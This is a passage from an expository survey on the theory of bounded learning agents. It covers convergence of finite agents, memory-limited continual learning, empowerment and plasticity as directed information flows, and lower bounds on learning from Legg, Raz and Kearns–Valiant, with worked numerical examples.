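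Putting the learner inside the agent makes the problem harder. The learner would use time and memory that the decision rules also need. What the agent learns may change which episodes it meets later, whereas the theorem requires episodes drawn from a fixed distribution. And if the program is too small for its world, it may have no stable best configuration to reach. Russell and Subramanian expect such an agent to adapt to the near future and rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete. They leave the theory of such agents for later work.

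### When a finite machine has stopped learning

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, put everything inside. Their *bounded agent* has a finite set of internal states, a starting state $s_0$, a policy $\pi$ and an update rule $u$:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

The internal state $s_t$ includes everything the agent carries with it, such as its memories, the weights of its neural network and the settings of its learning algorithm. Learning changes only $s_t$, while $\pi$ and $u$ stay fixed, so a fixed $\pi$ doesn't mean that the agent has stopped learning.

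Abel and colleagues instead offer two definitions of convergence. The first concerns behaviour. An agent's *minimal size* at time $t$ is the smallest number of internal states needed to reproduce everything the agent might still do in its environment. The agent has converged when its minimal size can no longer fall.

Agent B, for example, needs 2,047 internal states to be ready for every possible game, one for each string of up to ten hints. Within a single game the hints come in one fixed order, so 11 states would reproduce its behaviour from the start. After the tenth hint, B presses the same button forever, so one state is enough. Its minimal size has fallen from 11 to 1, and it has nothing left to learn.

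The minimal size is a whole number that never rises and never goes below 1, so it must eventually stop falling. Every bounded agent therefore converges in behaviour in every environment, even an agent that keeps forgetting and relearning the same things. If an agent goes through the same 500 states every year as it relearns, and needs all 500, its minimal size stays at 500 and it counts as converged. An agent that has "stopped learning" under this definition may still be replacing its knowledge, but no smaller machine could reproduce its behaviour from then on. The definition fits agent B better than the yearly relearner, which most people would say is still learning.

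The second definition concerns performance. Abel and colleagues compare the agent's expected performance across visits to the same internal state. They call the largest gap the agent's *distortion*, and say the agent has converged in performance when this gap stops shrinking. If the gap is zero, the agent's performance changes only when its internal state changes.

An agent's behaviour and its performance can converge at different times. Suppose an agent with one internal state always takes the same action, and the environment gives no reward for ten steps and a reward of 1 per step after that. The agent's behaviour has converged from the start, but its performance converges only at step 10. If an agent instead alternates between two actions for ten steps before settling on one, and the environment always gives the same reward, its performance has converged from the start and its behaviour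 converges at step 10.

The gap does not always shrink to zero. Abel and colleagues describe an environment with two positions, one leading to a reward of 1 and the other to a reward of −1. Their agent keeps a single set of value estimates for both positions, and its internal state does not record where it is. However long it runs, it can therefore be in the same internal state in both positions, even though the expected next reward differs between them.

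### A world larger than the agent

Dong and colleagues prove a regret bound that uses a closely related measure of distortion. In the long run, their agent loses at most four times the distortion per step, and in some environments even the best policy based on its summary of history loses at least the distortion. The time the agent needs to approach its long-run performance depends on the number of situations in the summary, not on the size of the world. So a small agent can learn quickly in a vast environment, although the policy it learns may be noticeably worse than the best one.

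The internal state of a typical learning agent can be divided into a record of its current situation, its knowledge of the environment, and other items such as the time on an internal clock. On a finite machine, these share a limited memory. An agent that records its situation in more detail can distinguish more situations, but it then has more to learn and less memory for what it learns. This is one reason to expect limits on acting and limits on learning to occur together.

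*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) defines the aim of an agent that never stops learning as maximizing long-run average reward under a limit on computation per step. An agent with limited computation and memory does best to keep what will be useful again soon and forget the rest, whereas an agent without those limits would never need to forget anything.

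This can make a fixed environment seem to change. Kumar and colleagues describe an agent that predicts electricity prices in a world with two seasons, each with its own unchanging pattern. An agent with a large neural network learns both patterns and can then stop learning. If the network can hold only one pattern, the agent does better by relearning each one when its season returns.

The button game can be adapted to show the cost. Suppose there are eight buttons, and separate random draws pick one right button for summer and one for winter, which stay the same every year. Each season lasts 90 days, and the agent presses one button a day. In the evening it receives a hint that gives the next of the three binary digits of that season's button. On the first three days of a new season its chances of being right are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so learning the button costs it

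$$\tfrac{7}{8} + \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2} = 2.125$$

in expected reward. A large agent has room for both button numbers and pays this cost twice in its life. A small agent has room for only one number and pays it every season. A third agent is also small, but it keeps the summer number and presses that button all year. Suppose the two buttons turn out to be different.

| Years | Large agent's regret | Small agent that relearns | Small agent that keeps the summer button |
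|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 92.1 |
| 10 | 4.25 | 42.5 | 902.1 |
| 40 | 4.25 | 170 | 3,602.1 |

Relearning is the better use of a small memory here, but that depends on how long the seasons last. If each lasted four days, relearning would earn 3.75 over the two seasons, while keeping the summer button would earn 4.

The relearning agent's loss is difficult to classify. In the first days of each season it looks like estimation error, as if the agent had not learned enough, but over the years it grows at a constant rate, as approximation error does. The agent's memory is too small to hold the policy "this button in summer, that one in winter", so a limit on capability forces it to learn again each season.

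### Forgetting and failing to take in

Kumar and colleagues measure this loss with information theory. The *entropy* of a quantity is the average number of bits needed to specify it, and the *mutual information* $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits that $X$ and $Y$ share. They consider an agent that predicts the next observation and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the observation that occurred. They prove that the agent's memory can improve its prediction by no more than the memory's entropy. For example, an agent that can store three bits can gain at most three bits of predictive information from its past.

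They then split the error that limited memory causes into two parts, *forgetting* and *implasticity*. Forgetting is the loss of useful information the agent once held, and implasticity is a failure to take in useful information from a new observation. Information counts in either part only if it would help with a future prediction and the agent doesn't get it again in time. In the seasonal game, the relearning agent forgets the summer button each winter, while the agent that keeps the summer button never takes in the winter hints. A small agent with room for a single number can avoid one of these errors only by making the other.

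Limited computation also makes learning speed matter to long-run performance, because the agent can never finish learning. If an agent could finish, its average reward over an endless future would not depend on how long it took. Kumar and colleagues point out that such an agent could waste its first 10,000 steps and still get the same long-run average as one that did not. In the seasonal game, however, an agent that needed six days instead of three to find each button would lose more reward every season.

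### Ignorance that computation does not cure

These results support the view that finite computation can cause both limits, but they don't show that it causes every shortfall in learning. With unlimited computation, agent B would still need its ten hints, and its regret would be the same on any machine that can store them. Kumar and colleagues allow for this by comparing the agent with an ideal predictor that has unlimited computation but only the same history. They attribute to the agent's memory only the error it makes beyond this predictor's. At the start of the button game, the predictor has no more information than any other agent.

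The view also requires a tighter connection between computation and memory than exists in principle. Kumar and colleagues concede that an agent with limited computation could store its whole history and consult only a few records at each step. They argue that limited computation still limits memory in practice, because larger networks take more computation to run and train, and larger stores take more to search.

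One of Kumar and colleagues' own results also separates the two limits. In a simple example, an agent tracks a hidden quantity $\theta_t$ that follows $\theta_{t+1} = \eta\theta_t + V_{t+1}$, where $V_{t+1}$ is random noise. At each step, the agent moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new, noisy reading. With a larger $\alpha$, it adapts faster but also discards old information faster. Kumar and colleagues cap how much information the estimate can carry about past readings, and they prove that the best $\alpha$ is the same for every cap. If the reading noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best $\alpha$ is about 0.59 for $\eta = 0.9$ and about 0.25 for $\eta = 0.99$, where the quantity changes more slowly. A smaller memory makes the predictions worse but doesn't change how fast the agent should adapt, which depends only on the environment.

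The result is narrow, because the best $\alpha$ changes with the amount of noise if one fixes the rounding noise instead of the information capacity. It is still a clear case in which a tighter limit on what an agent can hold doesn't change how fast it should learn.

### Two constraints in the same form

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, gives the fewest bits needed to describe something with at most a given amount of error. In a 2022 survey, Arumugam and colleagues describe how researchers apply it to both the channel from a limited agent's current state to its action and what the agent sets out to learn about its environment.

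Let $S$ be the situation the agent is in and $A$ its action. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the unknown environment and $\chi$ a *learning target*, which is whatever the agent tries to find out about $\mathcal{E}$ in order to act on it. A learning target can leave out details. If $D$ is the average loss per step that one will tolerate, the two problems are

$$\text{acting:}\quad \min_{p(A\mid S)} I(S;A) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(S,A)] \le D,$$

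$$\text{learning:}\quad \min_{p(\chi\mid \mathcal{E})} I(\mathcal{E};\chi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(\mathcal{E},\chi)] \le D.$$

If the machine's channel carries fewer bits per decision than the first minimum, the agent loses more than $D$ on average, even if it knows the environment perfectly. If the agent has gathered fewer bits about the environment than the second minimum, it can't yet act on any target that meets the standard, even with a perfect channel.

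Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with 1,000 junctions. At each junction either left or right is correct, with equal chances and independently of the others. The robot arrives at a random junction at each step and loses 1 if it turns the wrong way. About half the junctions call for each turn, so to be always right its action must carry about 1 bit about its location. If it may be wrong 10% of the time, the requirement falls to

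$$1 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.531 \text{ bits}.$$

The same formula gives the number of bits the robot has to learn about each junction, so it must learn 531 bits in all.

| | Needed for acting | Needed for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong, 1,000 junctions | 1 bit per decision | 1,000 bits in total |
| Wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 junctions | 0.531 bits per decision | 531 bits in total |
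| Wrong 10% of the time, 2,000 junctions | 0.531 bits per decision | 1,062 bits in total |

The learning constraint leads to a bound on regret. Suppose that at each step the square of the agent's expected shortfall, compared with a policy that already knows $\chi$, is at most $\Gamma$ times the information the agent gains about $\chi$ at that step. The total information it can gain is at most $I(\mathcal{E};\chi)$. Adding up the shortfalls with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and then adding the loss $D$ that the target itself allows at each step, gives

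$$\text{Regret}(T) \;\le\; \sqrt{\Gamma\, I(\mathcal{E};\chi)\, T} \;+\; D\,T.$$

If the robot finds out after each turn whether it was right, it loses 1/2 on average when it guesses at a new junction and gains 1 bit of information, so $\Gamma$ is 1/4 when the target is the whole map. Over 10,000 steps, the bound is then about 1,581. The actual expected loss is at most 500, since the robot has to guess at most once at each junction. For the target that is wrong 10% of the time, $\Gamma$ is about 0.30. The first term falls to about 1,265, but the second adds 1,000. An easier target therefore reduces the loss from learning but leaves a loss that grows for as long as the robot runs, much as a smaller policy class does.

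The robot's hardware has to both store the map and work out which way to turn at each location, so a defender of the view can rightly say that one machine supplies both kinds of bits. This explains why a poor machine may do badly at both tasks. But when the building doubles in size, the robot has twice as much to learn and needs no more bits per decision. A designer who knew only the robot's computing power would still need two separate calculations to find out whether it could learn the building and whether it could then drive in it.

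## The view that acting and learning are two directions of one information flow

Abel and colleagues use a single quantity for both acting and learning and change only its direction. They call the flow of information from an agent's actions to its later observations *empowerment*, and the flow from its observations to its later actions *plasticity*. In a 2025 blog post, Abel describes these as the capacities to steer and to adapt. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Hadi's (2026) notes from a talk and the discussion after it, includes Abel's comparison with three musicians who improvise together. A violinist has empowerment to the extent that her notes change what the others play, and plasticity to the extent that their notes change what she plays.

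### Directed information

Mutual information has no direction. If Alice's and Bob's messages match, the number of bits they share is the same whether Bob copied Alice or Alice copied Bob. In the 1970s Marko extended information theory to two parties who keep replying to each other, and in 1990 Massey defined *directed information* for this setting.

To calculate the directed information from Alice to Bob, one goes through the exchange message by message. At each point, one asks how much Alice's messages so far reveal about Bob's next message, beyond what his own earlier messages already reveal. The total over all messages is

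$$I(X_{1:n}\to Y_{1:n})=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_{1:i};\,Y_i\mid Y_{1:i-1}).$$

Here $X_{1:i}$ stands for Alice's first $i$ messages, $Y_i$ is Bob's $i$th message, and $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is the number of bits that $X$ and $Y$ share once $Z$ is known. If Alice speaks first in each round, Bob can answer her in the same round, but she can answer him only in the next. The flow from Bob to Alice therefore leaves out his latest message, and the arrow $\hookrightarrow$ marks this delay. Massey and Massey proved in 2005 that the two flows add up to the mutual information of the whole exchange.

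Abel and colleagues treat the agent as Alice and the environment as Bob, with actions and observations as the messages. They also generalize directed information to any two windows of time. The flow from the actions $A$ of steps $a$–$b$ to the observations $O$ of steps $c$–$d$ is

$$I(A_{a:b}\to O_{c:d})=\sum_{t=\max(a,c)}^{d} I(O_t;\,A_{a:\min(b,t)}\mid O_{1:t-1},A_{1:a-1}).$$

Exchanging $A$ and $O$ gives the flow in the other direction. The formula conditions on what happened before the windows, because an earlier event that affected both sides could otherwise look like influence between them. The *conservation law* still holds:

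$$I(A_{a:b}\to O_{c:d})+I(O_{c:d}\hookrightarrow A_{a:b})=I(A_{a:b};\,O_{c:d}\mid O_{1:c-1},A_{1:a-1}).$$

### Empowerment, plasticity and the mirror

Let $\Lambda$ be a set of agents and $\mathcal{E}$ a set of environments. The empowerment of $\Lambda$ in an environment $e$, and the plasticity of an agent $\lambda$ relative to $\mathcal{E}$, are

$$\mathfrak{E}(\Lambda,e)=\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda} I(A_{a:b}\to O_{c:d}),\qquad \mathfrak{P}(\lambda,\mathcal{E})=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}} I(O_{a:b}\to A_{c:d}).$$

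Empowerment is the most that any agent in the set could influence what it observes, and plasticity is the most that any environment in the set could influence what the agent does. With only one agent and one environment, there is nothing to maximize over, so both quantities measure the information that actually flows between the two. If the action comes first in each step, plasticity uses the delayed arrow. Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005, and their definition is the special case in which the agents choose all their actions in advance.

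An agent and an environment are both rules that turn histories into outputs, so they are the same kind of object. The agent's observations are the environment's outputs, and the agent's actions are the environment's inputs. The flow from the agent's observations to its actions is therefore also the flow from the environment's outputs to its later inputs, which is the environment's empowerment. So for any agent and environment, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. An agent also has no empowerment in an environment whose observations don't depend on the agent's actions.

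### A limit on the sum

The main theorem applies to all windows and to any single agent $\lambda$ and environment $e$. Let $|\mathcal{O}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ be the numbers of possible observations and actions, and let

$$m=\min\{(b-a)\log|\mathcal{O}|,\ (d-c)\log|\mathcal{A}|\}.$$

If empowerment runs from actions in $[a:b]$ to observations in $[c:d]$, and plasticity runs back from those observations to those actions, then

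$$\mathfrak{E}_{a:b\,\to\,c:d}(\lambda,e)+\mathfrak{P}_{c:d\,\to\,a:b}(\lambda,e)\le m.$$

Abel and colleagues call this bound tight. Under mild assumptions, some agent and environment have a plasticity of $m$, and some other pair has an empowerment of $m$. In each case, the other quantity is zero. Their proof for plasticity assumes that there are at least as many possible observations as actions, and that the observation window is at least as long as the action window and starts no later. The proof uses an environment that produces random observations and an agent that repeats them.

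As written, the formula for $m$ needs two small corrections. A window from $a$ to $b$ includes both ends, so it has $b-a+1$ steps, and the two logarithms should be swapped because the actions are the ones in $[a:b]$. For two windows of $n$ steps each, the bound is $n$ times the smaller logarithm. The bound holds because, by the conservation law, the two flows add up to the information that actions and observations share, which cannot exceed the information in either record.

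Suppose each action and each observation is either 0 or 1, and the agent acts first in each of ten steps. The bound is then 10 bits. An agent that repeats its last observation as its next action starts with action 0, unless it flipped a coin beforehand.

| Agent | Environment | Empowerment | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin at every step | Echoes each action | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| Repeats its last observation | Flips a coin at every step | 0 bits | 9 bits |
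| Flips a coin for five steps, then repeats its last observation | Echoes for five steps, then flips a coin | 5 bits | 4 bits |
| Flips a coin once, then repeats its last observation | Echoes each action | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Plasticity is only 9 bits in the second row because the agent takes its first action before it has seen anything. In the third row, the action at step 6 repeats an echo of the agent's own action at step 5, so it adds no plasticity. In the last row, the agent and environment respond perfectly to each other, but only one bit flows because neither produces anything new after the first coin flip.

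The last row also shows that the two quantities do not always trade off, since either one could rise by up to 9 bits before the other had to fall. According to Hadi's notes, Abel said at the talk that an agent must give up one to gain more of the other only when it is near the bound. An agent can also alternate between periods of high empowerment and periods of high plasticity.

The theorem also doesn't prevent an agent from having high empowerment in one environment and high plasticity in another. For example, an agent could choose its actions by coin flip until an observation doesn't match its action, then repeat its observations from then on. Over ten steps, it has 10 bits of empowerment in the environment that echoes its actions and more than 7 bits of plasticity in the one that flips coins.

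The bound depends on the number of symbols and steps, so a faster processor does not raise it. Csaky (2026) states in the working draft *Prediction and Empowerment* that if everything actions and observations share passes through an interface that carries at most $b$ bits, the two flows together cannot exceed $b$ bits. A wider interface can raise this limit, whereas the limits from finite computation lie inside the agent's own machine.

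### Training an agent to be plastic

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, ask what an agent would do if plasticity were all it pursued. A Bellman equation gives the value of a situation as the immediate payoff plus the discounted value of what follows. Theirs is

$$V^*(s,a)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a'\mid s,a,s')}{q(a'\mid s,a)}+\gamma V^*(s',a')\right],$$

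where $s$ and $a$ are the last state and action, $s'$ is the new state and $a'$ is the next action. The probability of $a'$ is $\pi$ once the agent has seen the new state, and $q$ before it has seen it. On average, the logarithm is the number of bits that the new state and the next action share, given $s$ and $a$. The agent therefore gains most when it can't predict where it will land and its next action depends on where it does land. The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.9 in the experiments.

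Lucas and Precup prove that repeated updates with this equation converge to a single solution, because each update shrinks the difference between any two sets of estimates by at least the factor $\gamma$. They also prove that the agent never needs to choose its actions at random. The next actions in different new states still have to be chosen together, since they all affect $q$. The number of combinations grows quickly, so Lucas and Precup use dynamic programming to discard the worse ones.

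The paper's smallest test case has two states and two actions. The agent can choose its next state in state 1 but not in state 0. The policy with the most plasticity takes action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1, and training converged to about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. The policy with the most empowerment chooses each action with probability 1/2 in state 0, and chooses the two actions with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 in state 1.

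The 0.92 figure seems to come from a looser measure than directed information per step. Action 0 in state 1 always leads to state 0, so under the plastic policy action 0 never occurs twice in a row. A sequence of two symbols with that restriction can carry at most about 0.69 bits per step. Ignoring earlier actions and assuming that state 0 is equally likely to lead to either state gives 0.92 bits. Lucas and Precup report a discrepancy between their equation and the directed-information definition, since policies with the same value sometimes differed in total plasticity.

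In another test, an agent steers across a five-lane road while a random wind pushes it left, right or not at all. Its least valuable action is to steer off the edge, where the wind makes the least difference to its next lane. The largest test is a grid of 35 squares, with two rooms joined by a bridge. In one room every action moves the agent to a random square of that room, and in the other it controls where it goes. The trained agent crosses the bridge to the random room, where its actions respond to each random move but have no effect on the next one.

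The equation rewards this, and Lucas and Precup left out external rewards to see what plasticity alone would produce. They call the work preliminary and propose to combine plasticity with empowerment and reward later. Still, the result shows that an agent that maximizes only plasticity may seek out noise from which it can learn nothing.

### Plasticity without learning

In the game with 1,024 buttons, plasticity measures learning well. Agent B receives ten hints, and its eleventh action reveals all of them. If the random draw of the right button counts as part of the environment, agent B's plasticity is exactly 10 bits, the amount it needed to learn. But an agent that repeats the results of coin flips for 11 steps also has 10 bits of plasticity, and it has learned nothing that could help it later.

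The measure can also miss learning. Abel and colleagues show that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because its actions determine everything it observes. An agent that learns the layout of a fixed maze by trial and error therefore has zero plasticity. Taking the maximum over a thousand fixed mazes still gives zero, because the agent scores zero in each one. The score becomes positive only if the environment includes a random draw of the maze.

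One remedy is to measure how observations influence an agent's current simple policy instead of its actions. Abel and colleagues mention this variant, along with one for the agent's internal state. By this measure, the agent that copies coin flips has no plasticity, because its policy never changes. However, an agent that switched between policies based on coin flips would still score highly. In *Artificial Agency Program*, another working draft, Csaky (2026) suggests reporting plasticity alongside the size or number of the agent's parameter updates. This would help separate learning from mere reaction, but a large update can also make an agent worse.

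The choice of time window matters too. At the talk, Abel suggested that a language model might have high plasticity within a single conversation and none over weeks or months if nobody updates its weights. He also described small experiments in which agents chose repeatedly between two options with random payoffs. Plasticity fell as an agent chose more of its actions at random, and reached zero when it chose all of them that way. A little random exploration can help an agent learn, so lower plasticity doesn't always mean poorer learning. (Agent plasticity, a test score for how much an agent gains on unseen tasks per unit of learning cost, is a different quantity.)

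### Empowerment without success

Suppose agent B has found the right button and can now see its reward. It presses that button every time and always sees a 1. Its actual empowerment is zero because neither its actions nor its observations vary. An agent that knows the right button but presses it only when a coin lands heads has 1 bit of empowerment per step and receives half as much reward on average.

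The maximum over a set of agents comes closer to measuring capability, particularly if the set is the agent's policy class. Abel and colleagues point out that restricting the set by limiting actions, memory or computation reduces the possible influence. But even this maximum measures how many outcomes an agent can bring about, not how good they are. A robot that can show any of 1,000 patterns on a screen has about 10 bits of empowerment, while a robot that can only choose whether to deliver a coffee has 1 bit.

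*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), a study of how children and adults experiment, also notes that empowerment ignores the reward value of outcomes. It argues that an agent that learns an accurate causal model of the world will necessarily gain empowerment. This is plausible when the agent learns about things it can affect, but Csaky uses simple constructions in *Prediction and Empowerment* to prove that it does not hold in general. An agent can identify a hidden state perfectly and have no empowerment, or have any chosen number of bits of empowerment and learn nothing about the hidden state. For example, a robot may control a light switch without finding out whether a door is latched.

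### Adding a task

Abel and colleagues suggest that a system may count as an agent only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment, and that designers should balance the two. They do not present either as a measure of success. At the talk, Abel said the framework leaves out goals, intentions and internal models. He proposed treating reward as a special part of the observation and measuring how sensitive an agent's actions are to it, but acknowledged that this would not show whether the agent's influence and adaptation serve a goal.

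Choosing the environments is another way to bring in a task. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) uses the definition of plasticity for agents that never stop learning, but only with environments that differ by meaningful changes. Plasticity can then be read as the capacity to adapt to change, though the result depends largely on which changes someone decides are meaningful.

In Csaky's more explicit proposal, the designer names a target, the part of the hidden state that the agent should find out about. The agent then gets credit for controlling something only if changing it would improve later evidence about the target or alter later reward. Controlling the screen patterns would no longer count, but controlling the coffee would. The target plays a similar role to the learning target in the delivery robot's regret bound.

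Adding a task also breaks the symmetry between the agent and the environment. The environment has no task of its own, so actions and learning can be useful only to the agent.

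## Whether a limit on one implies a limit on the other

If capability and learning ability were entirely separate, a designer could restrict one without affecting the other. Several theorems in computer science bear on whether this is possible. They concern programs that predict sequences or learn rules from examples. Such programs are simpler than agents, but an agent that learns usually has to do one or the other. Each theorem is about a particular limit, such as a program's length, memory or computing time, and the answer depends on the limit.

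### Short programs

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that can learn any sequence a computer could generate, but no computer can run it. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asks whether a simple program that computers can run could come close to this ideal. The program reads a sequence of zeros and ones and predicts each symbol before it appears. It can learn the sequence if, from some point on, it makes no mistakes. It has unlimited time, storage and data. Like Chollet, Legg measures complexity by program length. The complexity $K(p)$ of a predictor $p$ is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

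He proves that if $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity at most $n$, then

$$K(p) > n - c,$$

where the constant $c$ depends on neither $p$ nor $n$. The proof turns each predictor against itself. Given any predictor, one can write a program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of its guess, so the predictor is wrong about every symbol. For example, a predictor that first guesses 0 and then repeats the last symbol gets every symbol of 1, 0, 1, 0, … wrong. The contrary program consists of the predictor and a few fixed instructions, so its sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. Random guesses don't avoid this, because the contrary program can output whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess.

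Legg also constructs a predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity $n$ and is only slightly longer than $n$ bits. It runs all programs of up to $n$ bits side by side and follows one that agrees with the data. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no general method can tell which ones will. Legg therefore builds in the number of programs that never stop, which takes about $n$ bits to write down. The predictor could not have obtained this number from the sequence. In Chollet's terms the number is a prior, and learning a wide range of sequences requires a large one.

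A short program can still learn some sequences that are far more complex than itself. If a sequence starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros, a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the first million bits. A more useful short program looks for the shortest repeating pattern, so it can learn any sequence that repeats the same million random bits. It can then produce a million bits that appear nowhere in its code, but it needs memory to store them, so limiting a program's length does not limit the memory it uses.

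The sequences that require a long predictor are also unusual. Legg proves that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose $n$th symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. But after 100 symbols this predictor must run about $2^{101}$ programs for $2^{101}$ steps each, or about $6 \times 10^{60}$ steps in all. A limit on computing time brings the difficulty back for ordinary sequences, because Legg's argument works for any measure of complexity under which reversing a single bit adds little complexity. Any predictor that takes a given time per symbol fails on some sequence that takes hardly more time per symbol to generate. This version of the result matters more for real machines than the one about length.

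Legg's last theorem limits what people can prove about powerful learners. In any consistent formal system that can express the claim, there is a number $m$ such that, for $n > m$, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity $n$. If such a proof existed, a program could search through all proofs in order until it found one, then output the predictor it is about. The search program needs a fixed number of bits plus about $\log_2 n$ bits to specify $n$, so the predictor's complexity would be only about $\log_2 n$. For large $n$ this contradicts the first theorem. Legg estimates that $m$ is on the order of 1,000, and he expects the development of very general predictors to become mainly experimental at some point. The theorem doesn't rule out building such a predictor or proving weaker claims about it. Legg applies both results to agents that learn from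 reward, since they have to predict which actions lead to it.

### Small memories

Legg's predictors can reread the whole sequence before each guess, but a learner that must store its observations in its own memory may need far more experience if that memory is small. In the two-season button game, the small agent had too little memory to store the answer. *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) shows that learning can fail even when a learner has plenty of memory to store the answer, because it has too little for the intermediate work of finding it.

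Suppose a panel has 100 switches, and an unknown random selection of them is live. Each day someone sets all the switches at random, and a lamp lights if an odd number of live switches are on. The learner has to work out which switches are live. This is an example of *parity learning*. Write $x$ for the string of $n$ bits that has a 1 for each live switch, and $a_t$ for the settings on day $t$. Multiplying the two strings bit by bit and adding up the results gives the state of the lamp:

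$$b_t = a_t \cdot x \bmod 2.$$

With four switches and $x = 1011$, the first, third and fourth are live. If the settings are 1101, two live switches are on and the lamp stays dark.

With 100 switches, the answer fits in 100 bits. An agent that knows the answer can predict the lamp by going through the switches one at a time, using one more bit to track whether the running count is odd or even. A learner with enough memory can also find the answer easily. Each day gives one equation about $x$, and 100 independent equations determine it. If the settings are random, the learner needs 101.6 days on average to collect them. It can then solve them by elimination, which combines equations to remove one unknown at a time. But each equation takes 101 bits to store, so all 100 take 10,100 bits. According to Raz, a more compact method needs about $n^2/4$ bits, which is 2,500 here.

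A learner with little more than 100 bits can instead test one candidate for $x$ after another. A wrong candidate mispredicts the lamp within two days on average, but there are $2^{100}$ candidates, so the search takes about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ days.

Raz proves that a learner with too little memory needs exponentially many examples to find $x$ reliably. For any $c < 1/20$ there is an $\alpha > 0$ such that a learner with at most $cn^2$ bits of memory and at most $2^{\alpha n}$ examples finds $x$ with a probability of at most about $2^{-\alpha n}$. He assumes that the settings are random and that the learner can't return to an example it did not store. He allows unlimited computation between examples, so the limit comes only from memory. He also states the result with a threshold of $n^2/25$ bits, which is 400 bits for $n = 100$. However, the theorem describes what happens as $n$ grows and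 doesn't give the number of examples needed for a particular panel.

The proof starts with learners whose every memory state stands for a set of equations that $x$ satisfies. A state that nearly identifies $x$ stands for many independent equations. To reach one particular such state, the learner has to receive random examples that fit the state's equations, and each fit is exponentially unlikely. The learner needs a number of fits proportional to $n$, so its chance of reaching that state is about $2^{-kn^2}$ for some constant $k$. A memory of $cn^2$ bits has only $2^{cn^2}$ states, so if $c$ is small enough, the learner is unlikely to reach any state that nearly identifies $x$. Raz then shows that a learner of this kind can imitate any other learner if it has some extra memory, also a small multiple of $n^2$ bits.

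Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each correct prediction of the lamp, and its memory can hold $x$ but is below Raz's threshold. Its policy class contains a perfect policy for every possible panel, so its approximation error is zero. Yet for an exponentially long time it does hardly better than guessing, so its regret is about 1/2 per day, all of it estimation error. If someone tells it $x$, it earns the full reward from the next day on. A larger machine could learn $x$ and pass it on, as in Russell and Subramanian's theorem with a learner outside the agent. The memory limit therefore restricts what the agent can learn by itself much more than what it can do once it knows $x$.

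Later papers extend the parity result to other learning problems. *Extractor-Based Time-Space Lower Bounds for Learning* (2017) shows that a memory considerably larger than one example can still be too small to learn small decision trees or rules that depend on only a few variables. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) extends the result to polynomials of low degree, for example when the lamp depends on which pairs of switches are on together. *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021) covers parity when some of the answers are wrong.

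A learner might also go through the same examples more than once. Garg, Raz and Tal showed that with two passes, a parity learner whose memory grows more slowly than $n^{1.5}$ still needs a number of examples exponential in $\sqrt{n}$. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) covers any fixed number of passes.

### Rules that are easy to follow and hard to learn

Raz also turns his theorem into a method of encryption. Two people who share the secret $x$ can hide a message bit by adding to it the parity of $x$ and a random public string. An eavesdropper who wants to read later messages has to learn $x$ from examples, which takes a large memory. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) had used the same link between learning and eavesdropping earlier, but for an eavesdropper with plenty of memory and limited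 computing time.

In public-key encryption, Alice publishes a method for encoding messages and keeps the decoding method secret. In RSA, she picks two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send her the message 4, Bob computes $4^3 = 64$, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Alice uses the two primes to work out her private exponent, 7. She then computes $31^7$, divides by 33 and gets back the message as the remainder, 4.

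An eavesdropper, Eve, can encode any message, so she can produce as many pairs of coded and original messages as she wants. Each pair is an example of Alice's decoding rule. If Eve could learn the rule from these examples, she could read Alice's mail. With a product as small as 33, she could make a table of every message, but that is hopeless when the primes have hundreds of digits. The rule is short and easy to apply for anyone who has the private exponent.

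Kearns and Valiant simplify this rule until it can be written as a Boolean formula, which combines yes-or-no variables using "and", "or" and "not". Each example includes the coded message and the remainders from squaring it repeatedly, which Eve can compute herself. For the message above, these are 31, 4 and 16. Alice's exponent is $7 = 1 + 2 + 4$, so she only has to multiply these three numbers and take the remainder, which is again 4. The learner only has to predict the last binary digit of the original message. Alexi and colleagues had proved that anyone who can guess that digit slightly better than chance can recover the whole message.

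Kearns and Valiant require a learning method to work whatever the source of the examples. With high probability, it must produce a rule that is nearly always right on new examples from the same source. It must also do so in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. They prove that such a method for Boolean formulas, certain finite automata, or a simple kind of neural network could be used to break RSA. This holds whatever form the rule takes, provided that a computer can apply the rule in polynomial time, and even if the rule is only slightly better than guessing.

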